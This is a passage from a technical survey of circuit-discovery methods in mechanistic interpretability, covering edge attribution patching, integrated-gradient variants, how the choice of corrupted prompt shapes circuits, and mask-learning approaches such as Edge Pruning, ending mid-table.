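Syed and colleagues compared EAP and ACDC on IOI, Greater-Than and the Python task. EAP agreed best with the hand-found circuits on two of the tasks, and ACDC with the KL divergence did better on the third. EAP's success is surprising because it only approximates what ACDC measures, and the approximation was poor. On the Python task, EAP's scores explained only about a quarter of the variation in the true patching effects (R² = 0.27), and Syed and colleagues interpreted the fitted line as showing that EAP overestimates effects by about a factor of two.

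To see why, they took the edge with the highest EAP score and moved its value gradually from clean to corrupted. The logit difference rose at a decreasing rate, so its initial slope overstated the total rise. Evidently, a method can agree with a hand-found circuit without accurately estimating individual effects. Because the hand-found circuit is itself imperfect, a closer match to it does not necessarily mean a more accurate circuit. They recommend running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges, which worked better on the Python task than EAP alone.

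### Vanishing gradients

A slope-based estimate fails badly where the slope is zero but the function is not flat everywhere. For example, suppose a component with a single input a outputs min(2a, 1), which rises to 1 at a = 0.5 and stays there. At the clean value a = 1, the slope is zero, so EAP gives the input a score of 0, even though replacing it with the corrupted value 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

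The KL divergence causes the same problem for every edge. On an unaltered clean run, the divergence from the full model is zero, its minimum, so its gradient is also zero. Syed and colleagues therefore had to use measures such as the logit difference.

EAP also scores both inputs of the OR as 0, but for a different reason. The slope with respect to a is 1 − b, which is zero when b = 1. This score is exact because f is linear in a for any fixed b, so removing a alone changes nothing. For the AND, the slope is b = 1, and EAP correctly predicts that removing a lowers the output by 1. On both examples EAP gives exactly the same scores as noising, so it also misses inputs that can substitute for each other.

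Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, deal with zero slopes by borrowing integrated gradients, a technique for measuring how much each part of an input matters. It averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted prompt and the clean one. Their method, EAP-IG, scores an edge as

EAP-IG(u→v) = (z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ_{k=1}^{m} ∇_v L(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))

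In this formula x and x′ stand for the token embeddings of the two prompts, because the method needs points between the prompts and there is no halfway point between two words. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov use m = 5, which in theory makes the method about five times as slow as EAP. The method also works with the KL divergence, because the blended prompts give outputs that differ from the clean one.

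For min(2a, 1), the five points are a = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The slope is 2 at the first two and 0 at the rest, so the average is 0.8, which is close to the true effect of 1. More steps would bring the average closer.

In the OR and AND examples, both inputs move together along the path. With a = b = t, the exact averages are:

- OR: ∫₀¹ (1 − t) dt = 1/2
- AND: ∫₀¹ t dt = 1/2

Each input now scores 1/2, so the redundant components are detected. With only five steps, the scores are 0.4 for the OR and 0.6 for the AND, because the sum includes the clean end of the path but leaves out the corrupted end.

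Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov compared EAP and EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They rescaled faithfulness so that 1 matches the full model and 0 matches the corrupted run, and they also built circuits from the true patching effect of each edge, which shows how far single-edge scores can go without any approximation error. The results varied by task:

- On subject–verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet" should lead to "are"), EAP's circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 edges. Many of the heads EAP selected had no incoming edges in the circuit, so the final clean-up removed them. EAP also missed the edge from the input to the first MLP, which is essential here.
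- When the task was to name a capital's country, EAP-IG led EAP by at least 0.2 at every circuit size. On Greater-Than the lead was about 0.1 for small circuits.
- On IOI, with the logit difference as the measure, both methods levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits built from true patching effects soon passed 0.8.
- When the task was to name a category ("diamonds, and other" should lead to "gems"), EAP-IG with the KL divergence reached full faithfulness at 2,000 edges and EAP got about halfway. Even the true patching effects did not give circuits as good as EAP-IG's.

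Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov are wary of the last result because EAP-IG may have scored well there by leaving out heads that work against the right answer.

EAP-IG did better than EAP mainly on the top 50 or so edges, which matter most for a small circuit. Its errors in estimating patching effects were not consistently smaller than EAP's, and its ranking of all the edges agreed less well with the true ranking, so greater overall accuracy does not explain its success. The toy example suggests one way an inaccurate score could still help. EAP-IG gives an input a score of 1/2 in both the OR and the AND. The true effect of noising that input has size 0 in the OR and 1 in the AND, so the score is wrong for both, but it is more useful than 0 for deciding whether to keep a spare part.

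### AtP*, relevance patching and second-order corrections

Other work has tried to make the gradient estimates more accurate. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two ways in which attribution patching greatly underestimates important components. Their variant, AtP*, changes the calculation to address both, and they provide a method for bounding the probability that it still misses important components. They also compared fast substitutes for activation patching, and found that plain attribution patching beat all the other existing methods and AtP* improved on it.

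Relevance patching, described in *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, 2025), replaces the gradients in attribution patching with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the model's output backwards through the layers and divides it among the components according to fixed local rules. It still takes two forward passes and one backward pass, but it can be much more accurate. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large on IOI, attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with true patching effects, and relevance patching had one of 0.956.

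By mid-2026, neither AtP* nor relevance patching had fully corrected the errors of attribution patching. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, describe both as partial remedies and still call attribution patching a standard tool for finding important components. They argue that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch. Corrections that account only for the patched component, such as AtP* by their classification, would then miss most of the error. In three model families, the curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the component, and the two were almost uncorrelated.

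Their own correction adds the next term of the Taylor expansion. If δ is the change in a component's value, the true effect of the patch is

Effect = ∇L · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The first term is the attribution patching estimate. H is the matrix of second derivatives, which records how the slope changes. Zhang and Wang compute the second term with one extra backward pass, without building the full matrix, and divide its size by that of the first. If this ratio is near zero, the original estimate is probably sound, but as it approaches one, even the estimate's sign is in doubt. Researchers then need to correct only the components with doubtful estimates. For large changes, Zhang and Wang split the patch into smaller steps and correct each one. Using five steps reduced the error by up to 82 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B.

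These refinements bring the estimate closer to the true effect of a single patch, but that effect is 0 for either input of the OR. The formula of Zhang and Wang leaves the score at 0 because f has no curvature in a alone. AtP* also gives 0, to the extent that it estimates the patching effect accurately. The relevance patching score here depends on the rule chosen for dividing the product ab between its two factors.

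All of these methods rely on a corrupted prompt. Patching and ACDC take their replacement values from it, and the gradient methods use it to compute the difference z′_u − z_u. In EAP-IG it also sets one end of the path. A more accurate gradient estimate comes closer to the result of patching with the same corrupted prompt, so it does not correct for a badly chosen one. The methods can also be run with zeros in place of the corrupted values, but when Conmy and colleagues tried this with ACDC and the KL divergence, the AUC on IOI fell from 0.869 to 0.539.

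### Do single-edge scores ignore interactions?

One objection to scoring each connection separately is that components work together, so the importance of one depends on the state of the others. The toy examples make this objection more exact. The table gives the absolute value of each input's score and adds a component that averages its inputs.

| Method | a + b − ab (OR) | ab (AND) | (a + b)/2 (sum) |
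|---|---|---|---|
| Noising one input | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Denoising one input | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| ACDC, with τ below 1/2 | Keeps one input | Keeps both | Keeps both |
| EAP | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| EAP-IG, exact average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| EAP-IG, five steps | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The objection holds for noising and EAP on the OR, where they miss both inputs. It is weaker for ACDC, whose tests take earlier removals into account, and for EAP-IG, which moves the inputs together. However, the exact EAP-IG scores are identical in all three columns, so they show that both inputs matter but not how they combine.

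What the single-edge effects leave out is the interaction between a and b. The effect of removing both inputs is the sum of the two separate effects and a cross term:

- OR: 0 + 0 − 1 = −1
- AND: −1 − 1 + 1 = −1

Zhang and Wang omit these cross terms because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of components. They argue that the omission affects the scores of whole circuits but not the ranking of individual components. That is true if components are ranked by single-patch effects, but such a ranking puts both inputs of an OR at the bottom.

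Chen, Yang and colleagues propose a way to detect interactions that takes less computation: patching in both directions. They classify components as AND gates, OR gates, or ADDER gates, which add up separate contributions. They run the same discovery method once with noising and once with denoising, then compare the two circuits. Edges found only by noising belong to AND gates, edges found only by denoising to OR gates, and edges found by both to ADDER gates. They take the same number of edges from each run because ADDER edges end up in the wrong group if one circuit is much larger than the other.

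This largely answers the objection, since one-at-a-time tests can reveal an interaction if the researcher runs them from both the clean and the corrupted run. But they cannot reveal every interaction. Suppose a component has three inputs and outputs 1 when at least two of them are 1. Removing any one input from the clean run changes nothing, and neither does restoring any one input in the corrupted run. Both tests miss all three inputs, although ACDC would keep two of them and EAP-IG would give each a score of 1/3 with the exact average.

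The evidence from language models comes from GPT-2 small. Chen, Yang and colleagues first checked their labels on IOI by removing one or two edges into the same component. Removing a second edge did little further damage for AND gates, while removing one edge had hardly any effect for OR gates. For ADDER gates, removing two edges did much more damage than removing one. These results fit the definitions, but the check is not fully independent because the labels already reflect how the output responds to single patches.

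They then compared the gates that ACDC found on IOI with the head classes from the original study. OR gates almost always receive their inputs from heads of the same class, such as several Induction heads feeding one S-Inhibition head. AND gates usually combine different classes, as when an Induction head needs both a Duplicate Token head and a Previous Token head. ADDER gates often involve MLPs and tend to link early layers with late ones. This pattern makes sense if OR gates hold spare copies of the same function and AND gates join steps that are all required for the task.

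They classify the edges from the three Name Movers to the output as an ADDER gate, although Wang and colleagues had found that other heads largely make up for the loss of all three. The difference may lie in what each experiment removes. Ablating a whole head changes what every later head receives from it, so backup heads can respond, whereas patching only its edge to the output leaves the later heads' inputs unchanged. An edge-level search may therefore miss redundancy that appears when whole components are ablated.

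To test completeness, Chen, Yang and colleagues removed each circuit from the model and measured how much performance suffered. They tested circuits found by ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning, which learns all at once which edges to keep, on IOI, Greater-Than and a grammatical agreement task. For the same number of edges, removing circuits found by combining noising and denoising hurt performance more than removing those found by noising alone, so the former contained more of what the model relies on. The difference was largest for EAP, as expected from the toy example.

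Learning all the edges together does not solve the problem by itself. In a small artificial network with an OR gate, Edge Pruning also kept only one of the two inputs, and the starting values of its mask determined which one. When the goal is a faithful circuit with as few edges as possible, including the second input of an OR adds an edge without making the circuit more faithful. Circuits therefore miss backup components largely because of noising and the preference for small circuits, not only because edges are tested separately.

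Gate counts also depend on the method. ACDC found roughly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges, while EAP and Edge Pruning found far fewer OR edges, so the proportions are poor evidence of how GPT-2 is organised. However, ADDER gates contributed the most to the output on every task.

Adding denoising made little difference to the faithfulness of circuits from ACDC and Edge Pruning, though it clearly helped EAP. Denoising alone gave less faithful circuits because it misses parts of AND gates. Chen, Yang and colleagues concede that such similar faithfulness makes it hard to show that their more complete circuits are better than existing ones.

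## How the choice of corrupted prompt changes the circuit

As the Merkel and Biden prompts showed, patching between two prompts misses any edge that carries the same value on both, even if the model needs that edge for the task. EAP and EAP-IG score such an edge zero because they multiply by the difference z′_u − z_u. ACDC drops it at any positive threshold because it tests each edge while everything upstream is still clean. On this view, a circuit explains only why the model answers the two prompts differently, so different corrupted prompts should produce different circuits for the same task.

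### Three ways to corrupt one IOI sentence

Take the clean sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A researcher could corrupt it in at least three ways:

- *Swap the subject:* "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". Zhang and Nanda used this version.
- *Exchange the names throughout:* "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to".
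- *Use unrelated names:* "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". Wang and colleagues used this version.

The first two change the right answer from "Mary" to "John". The third has no right answer, because no name occurs twice. The roles that Wang and colleagues assigned to the heads imply what each corruption can reveal:

| Heads | Subject swapped | Names exchanged throughout | Unrelated names |
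|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | Hidden | Visible | Visible |
| Duplicate Token and Induction | Visible | Mostly hidden | Visible |
| S-Inhibition | Visible | Partly hidden | Visible |
| Name Mover | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Any that establish that a name comes next | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |

The top left entry follows from GPT-2's architecture. Each attention head reads only from its own position and earlier ones, so everything the model computes before the second "John" is identical in the clean and the subject-swapped sentence. For this task, the Previous Token heads act at the word after the first "John", so no search that uses this corruption can detect their contribution, however low the threshold.

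The other entries are predictions rather than measurements. When the names are swapped throughout, the repeated name still first appears in second place. The Duplicate Token and Induction heads mainly pass on that position, so their signal hardly changes. The S-Inhibition heads carry both the position and the name, but the swap leaves the position, which is the larger signal, unchanged and therefore hidden from the comparison. A search might find the Name Movers but few of the heads that direct their attention.

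Corrupted prompts with unrelated names reveal the most of the circuit, but they also change more than the task requires. A head could score highly because it carries information about names in general, even if it doesn't help find the repeated name.

### A toy model with a known algorithm

Nobody knows GPT-2's full algorithm for IOI, so researchers cannot use the IOI circuit to check which corruption gives the right answer. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) turned to models with a known algorithm, which a tool called Tracr makes by compiling short programs into the weights of tiny transformers.

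One of these models, X-Proportion, outputs at each position the proportion of characters so far that are "x". Given "y, x, z, x, w", it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4. It has two layers with one attention head each, but the program uses only the first layer's MLP and the second layer's head. One edge runs directly from the input to that head, and the model uses only the position of each character from this edge.

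The positions don't depend on the characters, so resampling replaces the edge's value with one that contains the same position information, and the circuit works without the edge. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the circuit fails without it.

Conmy and colleagues had included this edge in their reference circuit, but all three search methods they tested used or approximated resampling. The methods were a gradient-based importance score, a method that learns a mask over nodes, and ACDC. None fully recovered the reference circuit. When Miller and colleagues redefined the reference as the edges needed under resampling, all three recovered it perfectly. The same happened with a second compiled model, which reverses a sequence. Miller and colleagues had also converted two of the methods from nodes to edges, which may account for part of the improvement. ACDC already worked with edges,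 so it gives the cleaner comparison.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until the researcher specifies the ablation and the measure of the output. These choices affect which edges belong in the circuit. The compiled program uses the positions whichever ablation is chosen, but the circuit found by resampling takes them as given. For IOI, they recommend zero ablation to researchers who want the circuit to include the mechanism that determines that the output is a name, and mean ablation to those who don't.

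The result also means that in earlier comparisons of search methods, a method may have agreed poorly with a hand-found circuit simply because the people who found that circuit used a different baseline.

### How far the scores of published circuits move

Miller and colleagues also took three circuits that other researchers had found by hand, left them unchanged, and varied the way they ablated the rest of the model. The original IOI score of 87 per cent came from averages for whole heads, taken separately at each token position. Several small changes moved it:

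- Resampled values gave lower scores than averages when whole heads were ablated. For edges the difference was not statistically significant.
- Ablating edges instead of heads gave much higher scores. With edges at specific positions, which is the closest match to the circuit that Wang and colleagues described, the median was well over 100 per cent.
- Ablating at every position gave lower scores.
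- Averaging over more sentences with unrelated names gave steadily higher scores.
- Sentences that mention the subject first scored higher than those that mention the indirect object first.

The order of the arithmetic matters too. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4.0 and 0.5 on two sentences, and the circuit has 3.0 and 1.0:

- Average first, then divide: 2.0 / 2.25 = 89 per cent
- Divide first, then average: (75 + 200) / 2 = 138 per cent

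Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences before dividing. When the score is instead calculated for each sentence, the divisor is tiny wherever the model barely prefers the right name, and a few sentences score tens of thousands of per cent. Even the scores for the middle half of the sentences could span 50 percentage points. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

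A corrupted prompt can add information that favours a wrong answer, as tests of a circuit for recalling athletes' sports show. The model, Pythia 2.8B, completes sentences such as "Fact: Phil Simms plays the sport of" with one of three sports. When everything was replaced with averages, the model was right about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. When everything was replaced with values from an athlete in a different sport, it was right 0 per cent of the time, because those values favoured a wrong answer. The published circuit also scored 0 per cent under this second ablation. In Li and Janson's terms this is spoofing, and the score does not show that the circuit lacks useful information. The original researchers were also trying to find where the model recalls the fact, not to isolate a complete circuit.

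The third circuit, which completes Python documentation, performed much better when ablated edges were replaced with average values than with resampled ones. The researchers who found the circuit had resampled whole nodes. Miller and colleagues suggest that those researchers might have trusted it much less if they had resampled edges instead.

In all three cases the circuit stayed the same and only its score changed. Researchers who had seen different scores might well have identified different circuits, but testing this requires repeating the search with a different corruption.

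### Corruptions that remove the same information

Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Meets Biology*, ran such a comparison on ESM-3, a protein language model with 1.4 billion parameters. Proteins are chains of amino acids, and many contain a segment that appears twice, sometimes with mutations. The model's task was to fill in a masked amino acid in one copy, for which it can consult the other. Each corruption altered the copy without the mask:

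- replacing every amino acid with its most similar alternative, according to BLOSUM62, a standard table of evolutionary substitutions
- replacing half of them with their least similar alternatives
- shuffling the segment
- masking the whole segment

They first checked that these corruptions hurt the model's predictions far more than the same corruptions in another part of the protein. They then scored attention heads and MLPs with the node version of EAP-IG and looked for the smallest circuit that kept 85 per cent of the model's performance.

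The most similar substitutions gave the smallest circuits at every level of faithfulness. The circuits from the other corruptions contained most of the same components plus additional ones. Circuits found with one corruption also had comparable faithfulness when tested with another. Of the neurons found with similar substitutions, 83 per cent were also found when the segment was shuffled. Pomerants and colleagues conclude that the corruption affects the size of the circuit more than it affects the underlying mechanism.

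This is good evidence that a circuit can survive a change of corrupted prompt, though the test was fairly easy. All four corruptions remove the match between the two copies and leave the rest of the protein unchanged. None hides a step of the mechanism the way swapping the subject hides the Previous Token heads. The circuits also include nearly every MLP, which guarantees some overlap, and a larger circuit is more likely to contain a smaller one.

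The difference in size also fits the idea that circuits leave out the processing of information shared by the original and corrupted prompts. Similar substitutions preserve much of the segment's chemistry, so components that respond to chemistry alone should change less. Pomerants and colleagues interpret the smaller circuits as a sign that this corruption gives a better ranking of the relevant components. Both explanations may be true, since a corruption that changes less will both produce fewer irrelevant effects and hide more of the shared processing.

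### Contrasts that share too little

Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, tested a much wider range of contrasts on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Their circuits consist of features from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an internal vector as a short list of active features that ideally each stand for one concept. An edge links two features in successive chosen layers if both are active on the same prompt and they point in similar directions. The method keeps edges that occur more often on target prompts, such as toxic ones, than on contrast prompts:

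Score = P(edge on target prompts) − P(edge on contrast prompts)

This method involves no patching, and the two sets of prompts do not have to match pair by pair. The contrast prompts still serve as the corrupted baseline, because an edge that is equally common in both sets scores zero. The method then averages the features in the circuit into vectors that steer the model away from the behaviour.

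Saadatinia and colleagues kept the target prompts fixed and changed only the contrast prompts. Edge overlap below is the number of edges two circuits share, divided by the number in at least one of them. The effect is how much the measured behaviour fell after steering.

| Contrast prompts | Toxicity: edge overlap | Toxicity: effect | Sycophancy: edge overlap | Sycophancy: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
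| Original set | 1.000 | 0.167 | 1.000 | 0.070 |
| New sample of the same kind | 0.818 | 0.191 | 0.200 | 0.014 |
| Wikipedia text | 0.364 | 0.170 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| General web text | 0.071 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

For toxicity, using general web text as the corrupted prompts produced a circuit with almost none of the original edges, but steering with it still reduced toxicity. One reason is that averaging many features smooths out the differences between circuits. The two circuits' steering vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.60, where 1 means the same direction. Similar behaviour after steering is therefore weak evidence that two circuits describe the same mechanism.

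The method failed completely on sycophancy, here the tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion, when the baseline was unrelated text. The target prompts were multiple-choice questions, so the features that stood out against ordinary text included those for the multiple-choice format, and the score cannot separate these from features specific to agreement. The baseline shared so little with the target prompts that unrelated differences obscured the behaviour of interest. The IOI example shows that a baseline can also share too much with the clean prompt and hide parts of the mechanism.

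Matching the format of the contrast prompts did not always preserve the sycophancy circuit's effect. When Saadatinia and colleagues drew a new sample of contrast prompts of the same kind, the effect fell from 0.070 to 0.014, below the 0.02 they treat as noise elsewhere. When they redrew both the target and contrast prompts, the effect averaged 0.073, but they did this only twice. The circuit seems to depend on the particular contrast prompts, not just their format.

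### Replacements that favour another answer

*Explaining the Explainer* (van Breda and Acar, 2026) mostly found larger circuits with corrupted prompts that keep most of the original input than with a broad average. If shared information were all that mattered, those prompts should have given smaller circuits. The paper studied a symbolic regression model, a transformer that reads numerical data and writes a formula to fit it, and searched its encoder for the components that lead the model to write a particular operator, such as sin.

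The comparison covered three replacements. The first, the mean, was an average over 1,000 equations from training. The second, the resampled value, was an average over versions of the same equation with other operators in place of the target, excluding closely related ones. The third used a single related operator, such as cos in place of sin. The table also shows how often the right operator remained among the model's top three choices when every component was replaced, a rate that would ideally be close to zero.

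| Operator and replacement | Right operator still in top three | Components in circuit, judged by accuracy | Components in circuit, judged by logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| log, mean | 12% | 50 | 47 |
| log, resampled | 54% | 84 | 47 |
| log, replaced by exp | 33% | 70 | – |
| sin, mean | 0% | 57 | 52 |
| sin, resampled | 24% | 63 | 62 |
| sin, replaced by cos | 70% | 69 | – |

van Breda and Acar describe the resampled circuits for these operators as consistently larger, although the two log circuits judged by logit are the same size. Their explanation is that resampling excludes the target operator, so the circuit needs more components to preserve it. This resembles the spoofing in the sports example, because the circuit has to outweigh values that favour other operators.

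Resampling does not reliably remove the right answer. When every component was replaced by its value for cos, the model still had sin among its top three choices 70 per cent of the time. A test that removes the circuit and checks whether the behaviour disappears cannot work well under these conditions.

They recommend the mean because it gives smaller circuits and passes their tests more often. Across all operators and settings, 13 of their 28 circuits passed every test. However, smaller circuits are not always more faithful. The 50-component circuit is better than the full model at writing log, making it the first choice for 66 per cent of the equations compared with the model's 31 per cent, so it matches the model's behaviour poorly.

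### Generating corrupted prompts automatically

Several groups have tried to automate the writing of corrupted prompts. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe CircuitKIT, a software library from the company Lexsi Labs. A user can supply a spreadsheet of questions and answers with templates for the clean and corrupted prompts, or let the library write the corrupted ones. It has three main ways to change the answer:

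- replace a named person or place with another of the same type
- replace a word with another of the same part of speech that is also a single token
- reverse who does what to whom in a sentence

A corrupted prompt can also be a paraphrase of the original, or the original with an irrelevant sentence added. These edits should leave the answer unchanged, so they are useful for checking whether a finished circuit is robust but not for finding one.

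A corrupted prompt that is meant to change the answer can easily keep it by mistake. Suppose a generator replaces "The Colosseum is in" with "The Pantheon is in". The answer to both is "Rome", so replacing the location the model retrieved for one landmark with the location for the other would have no effect, even though retrieving it is the point of the task. The pair also makes the usual normalised faithfulness score meaningless, because the score divides by the difference between the clean and corrupted outputs. CircuitKIT warns the user about such pairs or stops with an error, depending on how the data was loaded.

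Token alignment is another common problem. By default, CircuitKIT discards prompt pairs of different lengths, but it can instead pad the shorter prompt with neutral tokens. Before a search, it can also run eight basic checks on a dataset, including whether the model answers correctly often enough and whether the two prompts produce sufficiently different outputs. It then rates the dataset green, yellow or red.

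Discarding bad pairs can bias the sample. Pomerants and colleagues kept only proteins for which the corruption changed the model's prediction, which ensures a clear signal. But a circuit found on such a sample describes the cases where the corruption works, and these may not be typical of the task. If longer names or more complicated sentences fail the checks more often, they will be underrepresented in the sample.

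Rules can also generate different corruptions for different steps of a task. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, did this for logic puzzles that a model solves step by step from given facts and rules. They used four procedures:

- Change a fact that the solution uses, to find heads that read facts and choose which one to use next.
- Rewrite the conditions of two rules, to find heads that decide when enough facts have been chosen.
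- Change the condition of a rule that the solution uses, to find heads that select the rule.
- Change the worked examples in the prompt so that they search for the answer in a different order, to find heads that pick up the overall strategy.

They then patched clean values into the corrupted run. They classed a head as reading the information if patching it at the altered words restored the original choice, and as making the decision if patching it just before the choice did so.

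This approach deliberately holds the other steps roughly constant in each corruption so that shared information drops out. The heads' labels therefore depend heavily on how the corruptions are designed. A head is labeled a fact reader because it responded when a fact changed, but it may respond to other changes too. Disabling the identified heads greatly reduced performance on logic benchmarks and only slightly reduced it on a test of general knowledge. This supports the claim that the heads matter for deduction, but it does not confirm their separate roles.

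A generator of this kind can guarantee that the correct answer changes, but the model's answer may stay the same. On these puzzles, Qwen3-8B took the right step about 65 per cent of the time and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct about half the time. Researchers therefore need to run the model on both prompts and check that its output changes before using the pair to search for a circuit.

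## Learning which connections to keep all at once

ACDC and the attribution methods judge edges one at a time and then assemble a circuit from the results. Joint optimisation works on the whole circuit from the start:

1. Give each edge from node j to node i a mask value z_ji between 0 and 1. Node i then receives z_ji·y_j + (1 − z_ji)·ỹ_j from node j, where y_j is the normal output of j and ỹ_j is the baseline. At 1 the edge works normally, at 0 it is ablated, and at 0.7 it carries a blend.
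2. Run the model with these blends and compute

   Loss = D(full model, masked model) + λ · (sum of the mask values)

D is a distance between outputs, usually the KL divergence, and λ is the penalty for keeping an edge.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every mask value, move all the values slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat a few thousand times. The model's weights stay fixed.
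4. Round each mask value to 0 or 1. The edges with value 1 form the circuit.

Joint optimisation, like EAP, gets a gradient for every edge from one backward pass. EAP runs this pass once, on the intact model, whereas joint optimisation repeats it after each update, so an edge's gradient depends on how much the search has already weakened the other edges.

### The OR and AND examples with a mask

In the OR example, f = a + b − ab, both inputs are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The masks therefore turn the inputs into z_a and z_b. With 1 − f as the distance from the full model's output, the loss is

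Loss = (1 − z_a)(1 − z_b) + λ(z_a + z_b)

For any fixed z_b this is a straight line in z_a, and the reverse also holds, so the lowest value lies where both masks are 0 or 1:

- Keep both inputs: 2λ
- Keep one input: λ
- Keep neither: 1

For every λ between 0 and 1, the optimum keeps one input and drops the other. Joint optimisation accounts for the interaction, since it never discards both inputs, whereas noising gives both a score of zero. But the circuit is incomplete even when the search finds the optimum, because keeping the second input would only add λ to the loss.

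In the OR experiment by Chen, Yang and colleagues, the starting values determined which input survived because gradient descent widens any gap between the two masks. The slope of the loss is λ − (1 − z_b) for z_a and λ − (1 − z_a) for z_b, so the gap grows at a rate proportional to its size, and the input whose mask starts slightly higher survives.

For the AND, f = ab, the loss is 1 − z_a·z_b + λ(z_a + z_b). The loss is 2λ if both inputs are kept and 1 if neither is, so the optimum keeps both when λ is below 1/2. Gradient descent can still miss this optimum. The slope for z_a is λ − z_b, so if both masks start below λ, both fall to zero. It is safer to start near the full model and raise the size penalty λ gradually.

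### Why the masks are sampled

Gradient descent can also settle on mask values between 0 and 1. Take the earlier component that outputs min(2a, 1), with a clean value of 1 and a baseline of 0. Its masked output is min(2z, 1), so z = 1/2 already gives the correct output with half the penalty for keeping the edge, and the search stops there. Rounding z down to 0 then changes the output from 1 to 0, while rounding it up to 1 gives a larger circuit than the one the search was penalized for.

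Drawing the masks at random during training, and learning the probabilities, keeps the search from settling on a fraction of an edge. If z is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the expected loss is (1 − p) + λp, which is lowest at p = 1 for any λ below 1. Li and Janson give the same reason for sampling, to avoid getting stuck at intermediate values.

A coin toss has no useful slope, however, because a tiny change in p usually leaves the result as it was. Researchers work around this in several ways:

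- *Gumbel-sigmoid.* Draw u uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute s = σ((ln(u/(1 − u)) + θ)/β). The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, θ is the learned parameter, and a low temperature β pushes s towards the ends of the range. All the randomness is in u, so s changes smoothly with θ. It never reaches exactly 0 or 1.
- *Hard concrete.* Stretch s to the range from −0.1 to 1.1 and clip it: z = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1)). With β = 0.66 and θ = 0, the mask is exactly 0 in 17 per cent of draws, exactly 1 in another 17 per cent, and in between in the rest. At θ = 3 it is exactly 1 in 80 per cent and exactly 0 in 1 per cent. The size penalty uses the probability that z is above 0, which has a simple formula in θ.
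- *Straight-through gradients.* Run the model with masks of exactly 0 or 1, but compute the gradient as though a smooth curve had produced them. The gradient is biased, but every forward pass tests a circuit that could actually be the final one.

A hard-concrete mask can still often take values between 0 and 1, so the rounded circuit may behave differently from the masked model trained during the search. Its faithfulness has to be measured again after rounding.

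### Subnetwork probing

The technique came to circuit discovery from probing, which tests whether a network's internal values encode a property such as a word's part of speech. The usual probe is a small new network trained on those values, which may learn the task by itself. In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) searched for a subset of the existing weights that does the task when all the others are set to zero. They learned hard-concrete masks for BERT, an older Google language model, and trained a simple output layer alongside them. They kept the penalty on subnetwork size at zero for the first quarter of training, then raised it gradually.

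On dependency parsing, which identifies the grammatical relations between words, the subnetworks scored 86.9, compared with 76.7 for the usual probe. On a copy of BERT with random weights, where a good probe should fail, the subnetworks scored 39.8 and the usual probe 42.8. For part-of-speech tagging, the subnetworks still reached 71.5 on the random copy. The trained output layer must account for some of that score, but the result shows a risk for circuit discovery, because choosing which weights to keep is a kind of training and can produce abilities that the original network did not have.

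Subnetwork probing also differs from later circuit searches in that it rewards correct answers, whereas a search for a faithful circuit rewards agreement with the full model, including its mistakes. Conmy and colleagues adapted the method to learn masks over nodes and found that this version did worse than ACDC. The original version, which masks individual weights, is still used, for example in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025).

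### Edge Pruning

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues moved the masks to edges in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*. For the baseline, they run the full model on a corrupted prompt, store every node's output, and use those outputs as the ỹ_j in the blend.

In an ordinary transformer, all the nodes at a given depth read the same residual stream. Here each node reads its own blend of earlier outputs, so the program has to store all those outputs separately instead of keeping a running sum, which takes much more memory.

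Edge masks alone had trouble reaching very small circuits. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore added a mask for each node and multiplied every edge's mask by that of its sending node, so that a single number can remove all of a node's outgoing edges. They also replaced the fixed price λ with a target t for the share of edges removed. If s is the current share, the penalty is

λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²

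The search adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ to increase the penalty while the masked model misses the target. The target starts at zero and rises over the first 2,500 of 3,000 steps, so the search begins close to the full model. The final rounding uses a threshold that makes the share of masks rounded to 1 equal to the average mask value. This preserves the circuit's size but may change its behaviour.

Earlier studies had often tested circuits on the same prompts they used to find them. Bhaskar and colleagues used separate sets, with 200 prompts for finding circuits and 36,084 for testing them, on a version of IOI with 30 templates. In GPT-2 small, their circuit with 1.2 per cent of the edges was as faithful as an ACDC circuit with 3.2 per cent. On easier tasks, such as IOI with a single template, the methods differed little unless the circuits were very small. Bhaskar and colleagues suspect that scoring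 edges one at a time is good enough for such tasks.

They also compared the methods on larger sets of IOI prompts, using one H100 graphics processor and keeping 3.4 per cent of the edges each time:

| Method | KL, 200 prompts | Time | KL, 100,000 prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
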